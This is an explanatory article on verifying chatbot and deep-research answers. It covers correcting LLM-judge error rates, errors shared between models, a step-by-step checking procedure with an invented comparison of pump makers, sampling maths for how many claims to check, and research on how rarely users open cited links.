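If researchers know how often a judge errs in each direction, they can correct the failure rate it reports. Suppose a judge flags 90% of bad claims and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, and 250 of 1,000 claims are bad. It flags 225 of the bad claims and 75 of the 750 good ones. The observed failure rate is therefore 30%, when the true rate is 25%. The correction works backwards from the observed rate:

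$$\text{true rate} = \frac{p - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 25\%$$

Here $p$ is the share of all claims that the judge flagged, $s$ is the share of bad claims it flags, and $f$ is the share of good claims it flags. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

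With this judge, the observed failure rate is too high when fewer than half of the claims are bad and too low when more than half are. If only about 1% of claims were bad, the observed rate would still be 11%. The audit of Google's AI Overviews also reported 11%, but its annotators reviewed 60 unsupported verdicts and found no false alarms, so its judge must have wrongly flagged good claims much less often than this one does.

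The judge's error rates are also estimates. If people had measured them by labelling 100 bad claims and 100 good ones, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 30% for the true rate of bad claims, however many claims the judge had processed. About nine tenths of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so it would make sense to label more good claims than bad ones.

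Applied to PwC's study of research agents, the formula gives very different results depending on how accurate the judge is assumed to be. In that study, 46% of the median model's citations failed the test on facts. Leung and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini flagged about 86% of bad citations and 18% of good ones. If PwC's judge flagged citations at those rates, the true failure rate was about 41%. With the rates for gpt-oss-120b (98% and 47%), the formula gives a failure rate slightly below zero.

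A negative rate is impossible, so the judge can't have rejected 47% of good citations in that study. Only 23% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations failed, so the judge can't have rejected much more than 23% of that model's good citations. Error rates measured on a report full of deliberate traps evidently don't carry over to ordinary reports.

The formula is also useless if the judge misses everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents in which the judge flagged nothing and people confirmed 23 defects, yet the corrected rate was still zero or less. The correction also relies on the human labels being right, which is doubtful for research reports if specialists miss as many errors as they did in the DeepFact study.

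### Errors that the writer and the judge share

A judge model may have learned the same things in training as the model that wrote the answer. In Anthropic's sample answer about Claude Shannon, the quoted passage didn't mention Petoskey, his birthplace. A judge that had learned in training where Shannon was born might still mark the birthplace as supported. If both models had learned the wrong town, a judge asked whether the claim was true might mark it as correct.

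Different models often make the same errors in general tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this especially among accurate models and among models from the same developer. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which summarizes that work, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some benchmarks. On a question with four options, this would happen a third of the time by chance.

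Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one short text followed from another, which is close to what a citation judge does. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, they provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

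The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors were independent, models this accurate would almost never all be wrong together.

Kohli deliberately included many examples on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are matters of opinion. Judges should make fewer errors when both the claim and its source are clear. But using a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the decision-making models. Shared training could explain this, but so could unclear scoring rules or disagreement among the human raters.

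There is less direct evidence on citations. SourceCheckup's GPT-4 judge agreed with doctors on 88% of statements written by GPT-4 and 89% of those written by Claude. It showed no sign of favoring GPT-4's statements, though the Claude sample had only 100 pairs. A judge given the cited page also has less need to rely on memory than one checking whether a claim is true.

When a judge does favor one model, the correction can rank two models in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for every model under test. Suppose 25% of model A's claims and 22% of model B's are bad. The judge flags 90% of B's bad claims but only 70% of A's, because it shares some of A's mistakes, and it flags 10% of good claims from both. If researchers use the 90% figure for both models, the formula gives the correct 22% for B but about 19% for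 A, so A wrongly appears more accurate than B.

Comparing several judges won't reveal such errors if they all make them because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, consistent shared errors leave no contradiction to detect. People therefore need to check a random sample of the claims the judge approved as well as the ones it flagged.

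## A procedure for checking a web-sourced answer, with a worked example

Automatic checkers leave some of the work to people, and most people have one answer to check and limited time. The steps below combine checks from the earlier cases, including the binding check for financial figures. The table also shows how to divide the work between software and a person.

| Step | What software can do | What needs a person |
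|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the answer and its pages, with the date | Nearly all of it | Saving pages behind a login |
| 2. List the claims | A first draft | Restoring what the split left out or distorted |
| 3. Rank them by the harm an error would do | Very little | Deciding what the answer is for |
| 4. Check that each source exists and is the one named | Most of it | Opening pages that block automated visitors |
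| 5. Find the supporting passage | Suggesting passages | Reading the text around them |
| 6. Check each number's binding | Comparing figures with tagged company accounts | Reading headings, units and footnotes elsewhere |
| 7. Redo the calculation | The arithmetic | Choosing the inputs and the formula |
| 8. Judge the source | Looking up ratings of the site | Deciding whether the source suits the question |
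| 9. Look for independent confirmation | Searching, and spotting copied text | Working out whether pages share an origin |
| 10. Record the claim as supported, contradicted or undecided | Proposing a verdict | Making the final decision |

Software gets less reliable as the steps require more judgment. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) tested a program that checks the references in research papers. The right passage was among the program's top three 98% of the time when the cited source was an abstract, but only 68% of the time when it was a full paper. The program's verdicts matched a person's 71% of the time, and in many of the mismatches it chose "partially supported" where the person chose "supported". It also found a free full text for only 57.6% of references, so a person would have to obtain many of the others.

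Some courts want a person to do part of this work. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, proposed a rule in September 2026 that would require a person to verify the cited authorities, quotations and citations in filings prepared with generative AI. The paper, which presents an automatic checker, argues that relying on a tired person to remember to check doesn't scale.

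### An invented answer

Suppose a water company is choosing between two makers of industrial pumps, and an employee asks a chatbot to compare them. The companies, figures and sources in this example are invented.

| | Sentence in the invented answer | Cited source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company A had revenue of 4.2 billion in 2025. | A's annual report |
| 2 | Company B had revenue of 3.75 billion in 2025. | B's annual report |
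| 3 | A's revenue therefore exceeds B's by 12%. | None |
| 4 | A employs 18,000 people. | A page on A's website |
| 5 | B's main factory opened in 2019. | A trade magazine's profile of the factory |
| 6 | A's new pump uses 30% less electricity than its old one. | Two news articles |

The employee saves the answer and the six cited pages, because the chatbot might answer differently next time and the pages may change. Every verdict also needs a date. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) found that the answers to 46% of its 85 questions about misleading information from Japanese social media could change over time.

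The answer has six sentences but at least seven claims, because sentence 3 also assumes that the two revenue figures are comparable. That assumption is easy to miss unless the employee writes it down as a separate claim.

Pumps run for years, so the electricity claim could be the most expensive one to get wrong. The companies' size matters less, and the factory's opening date hardly matters. Ranking the claims saves a lot of work when an answer contains plenty of background. The answers Niwa and colleagues studied averaged 11.3 claims, only a quarter of which answered the question directly. All six language models they tested were worse at verifying those central claims than the supplementary ones, so a person should check the central claims first.

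### A dead link and a missing fact

Five of the six links work, but the one for A's workforce gives an error. The Wayback Machine has a copy of the page from 2022, so the address was real but no longer works. The archived page lists 18,000 employees, but A's 2025 annual report, which the employee already has open for the revenue figure, gives 16,500. The claim was true in 2022 and is now out of date.

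The employee also checks that the working links lead to the right documents. A link to "A's annual report" could open a subsidiary's report, or last year's. In an audit by Mocan and colleagues, about 7% of the papers their program downloaded weren't the ones cited.

The magazine's profile of B's factory describes the machines and the workforce but doesn't give the factory's opening date. The employee searches the page for "2019" and finds only the date of a photograph, then reads the text in case it gives the opening date in other words, such as "six years ago". It doesn't, so the claim stays undecided. Since the opening date doesn't matter to the purchase, the employee leaves it out instead of looking further.

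### The right division in the wrong currencies

Both revenue figures are in the annual reports, and 4.2 divided by 3.75 is indeed 1.12. But the column headings show that A reports in euros and B in dollars. At 1.10 dollars to the euro, A's revenue is 4.62 billion dollars, and the comparison changes:

$$\frac{4.2}{3.75} - 1 = 12\% \qquad\qquad \frac{4.2 \times 1.10}{3.75} - 1 \approx 23\%$$

Here the mistake made A's lead look smaller than it was. If A had reported in dollars and B in euros, the real gap would have been only about 2%. The employee should use the average exchange rate for 2025, because the companies earned the revenue over the whole year, and note the rate next to the result. The employee should also check that both financial years cover the same months.

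People easily miss errors like this. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to compare cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool that was built on GPT-3.5 and gave no links. In the last comparison, the tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the figure with the seats down. Of the people using the tool, 47% chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

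Eleven people sent the tool four or more queries for that comparison, and all of them received accurate figures and chose correctly. Most of those who chose incorrectly had pasted the whole question into a single query. Eleven people is a small sample, but looking up each figure separately is an easy precaution.

### Two articles, one press release

A company's annual report is a good source for its revenue but a weaker one for the efficiency of its new pump, because the company has an interest in making the pump look efficient. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) criticizes methods that treat quality as a fixed property of a page, because the same source can suit one question and not another.

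The two articles about the pump share several sentences and the same quotation from A's chief engineer. Both have copied A's press release, so they count as one source, the seller. They show only that A claims a 30% saving. The employee could ask A for the test report, or look for measurements from a laboratory or another customer.

Scientific papers repeat one another's claims too. Mocan and colleagues describe an unsupported claim about muscle damage that spread through a network of 242 papers because authors kept citing one another. Searching for more pages can therefore mislead the person checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes five earlier experiments in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

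The employee's final record includes wording that is safe to use:

| | Verdict | Wording to use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supported | A had revenue of €4.2 billion in 2025 |
| 2 | Supported | B had revenue of $3.75 billion in 2025 |
| 3 | Contradicted | A's revenue was about 23% higher, at $1.10 to the euro |
| 4 | Contradicted | A had 16,500 employees, according to its 2025 report |
| 5 | Undecided | None |
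| 6 | Undecided | A says its new pump uses 30% less electricity |

A record should also include the supporting passage, its web address and the date of the check, so that someone else can repeat it. "Undecided" is a normal result. In the study by Niwa and colleagues, it was the verdict on 29% of the 1,913 claims, although the annotators had pages to consult for all but two.

### How many claims to check

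The invented answer is short enough to check completely, but a deep research report may not be. Even a low error rate adds up over a long text. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that 40 claims are all right is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 13\%$$

Such a report would contain two errors on average. Real errors tend to cluster, as they did in Google's AI Overviews, so more reports would have no errors than if errors occurred independently, and the rest would have more errors each.

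Checking a random sample gives an idea of how good the rest is. If a reader finds no errors in $k$ randomly chosen claims, the highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

With 60 claims, the limit is about 5%. One error among them would raise it to about 8%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same formula to work out how many AI drafts someone must check before it is safe to stop.

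The sample has to be random, because a reader who picks the links that are easiest to open will probably overestimate the report's accuracy. But claims that could do serious harm should be checked whether or not they are drawn. In a report with 200 claims, a reader could check the ten most important and then 60 drawn at random from the other 190. If all 60 are right, the remaining 130 could still contain as many as seven errors. That estimate assumes that the reader notices every error in the sample, and the specialists in the DeepFact study missed many.

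Whether checking is worth the time depends on what a missed error would cost. Lijo derives the error rate above which checking pays:

$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one, $c$ is the loss from missing it, and $R$ is the time it takes to fix it once found, all in minutes. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10, and missing it loses ten hours. Checking then pays off if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If missing it lost only half an hour, the threshold would be 25%. The model allows for at most one important error per draft, which is unrealistic for a long report, but it explains why the same answer may need checking for a contract and not for a pub quiz.

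### What readers do with the links

Most readers check much less than this. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a UK survey that Ipsos conducted for the AOP, a publishers' association. In the results, published in July, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode. The association has an interest in the subject because publishers lose visitors when people don't click. The question also covered only links to media sites.

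Another survey appears to show more clicking among people who use chatbots for news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of all respondents in 27 markets said they always or often clicked through to news sources from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines. But only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so the 4% is a little under half of those users. Chatbot users were also more likely than search users to say they clicked to verify the information.

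People may overestimate how often they click links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Pew* (2025) reports research by the Pew Research Center in which 8% of Google users clicked through to a website when an AI Overview appeared, compared with 15% when none did. 1% clicked a link inside the overview.

Even people whose task is to judge an answer may not open its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, at about 12%, yet satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. Making links more prominent may not change this much. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, tested four designs in an experiment with 394 people. Participants hovered with the mouse much more when sources were more visible, but they rarely clicked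 in any of the designs.

### Do citations raise trust even when they are bad?

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 4,927 US adults in which adding reference links made people trust AI search results more. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones.

A smaller experiment found that citation quality did matter somewhat. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions, then showed them answers with no citations, relevant ones, or ones taken at random from other people's questions. Random citations still raised trust, but less than relevant ones. Participants checked the citations in only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and checking meant only hovering over a citation number to see the address. When people had checked random citations, they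 trusted the answer about as much as they trusted answers with no citations (7.55 and 7.73 out of 10).

The two results may differ because a random address is often obviously irrelevant, while an invented one can look right. In either case, a citation misleads people most when they never look at it.

*Search Arena* (2025) found a similar pattern in ratings from general users, collected on a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. Irrelevant citations improved an answer's chances of being preferred almost as much as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. By contrast, researchers judging answers about scientific literature in *SciArena* (2025) clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 of those comparisons and found that the researchers preferred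 fewer citations overall but a wider range of sources. The researchers had access to the sources and knew the field, but most readers of a chatbot's answer lack at least one of those advantages.

People can also rely on a familiar name instead of checking. In a second article on the UK survey, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, Reeves reports that more than 90% of people trusted an answer if they completely trusted its source, compared with about 25% for a neutral source. That trust is reasonable if the source contains the claim, but not when a chatbot attributes a false story to a respected magazine, as Meta AI did with *Le Point*.

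Trusting an answer too much does harm mainly by reducing checking, at least in a test Lijo ran on an AI reviewer. The reviewer, a Claude model, could look up figures in company filings to check short financial briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When Lijo told it the error rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure at the end. When it was given the true rate, none did. Every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. The test is not direct evidence about people, but it is a good reason not to tell an AI reviewer that the draft is probably fine.

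### Checking compared with doing the research

Checking can easily use up the time that a chatbot saves on a small question. People comparing cars took 1.6 minutes per comparison with the GPT-3.5 tool and 3.4 minutes with ordinary search, and they were about equally accurate with either when the tool was right. Opening a couple of pages to check the answer could take as long as the 1.8 minutes saved.

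For longer work, reviewing a draft is usually much quicker than doing the task yourself. Lijo cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a result. Even if the AI's draft were instant and always good enough, the work would go at most 3.7 times as fast. GPT-5's drafts beat the expert's own work only 39% of the time, and if the expert had to redo the rest, the work would go 1.12 times as fast. The 109 minutes were spent grading finished work, so a review that includes opening every source could take longer.

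Good tools can shorten the check. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students reviewed research papers with and without a report that linked claims to evidence. They found 9.4 problems per paper in 24.8 minutes with the report, compared with 5.6 in 95.6 minutes without it. The 24.8 minutes exclude the time the software took to prepare the report. Reviewing a paper also differs from checking a chatbot's answer, so the saving may not carry over.

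Professional checking is expensive even when someone else has already collected the pages. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators' judgments, or roughly $85 for an average answer. The length of an answer is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. A single sentence about a drug interaction could take longer than a page about football results. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), the time depends on how new the material is, what evidence exists, how much the reader knows and what is at stake.

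People who do their own research may also remember more of it. In an experiment reported in *Althea* (2026), people who had done their own searches judged 77.1% of claims correctly in a later test, compared with about 58% for people who had checked claims with a chatbot. The comparison is imperfect because the chatbot users' scores cover only claims they had seen before, but that should have made the test easier for them.
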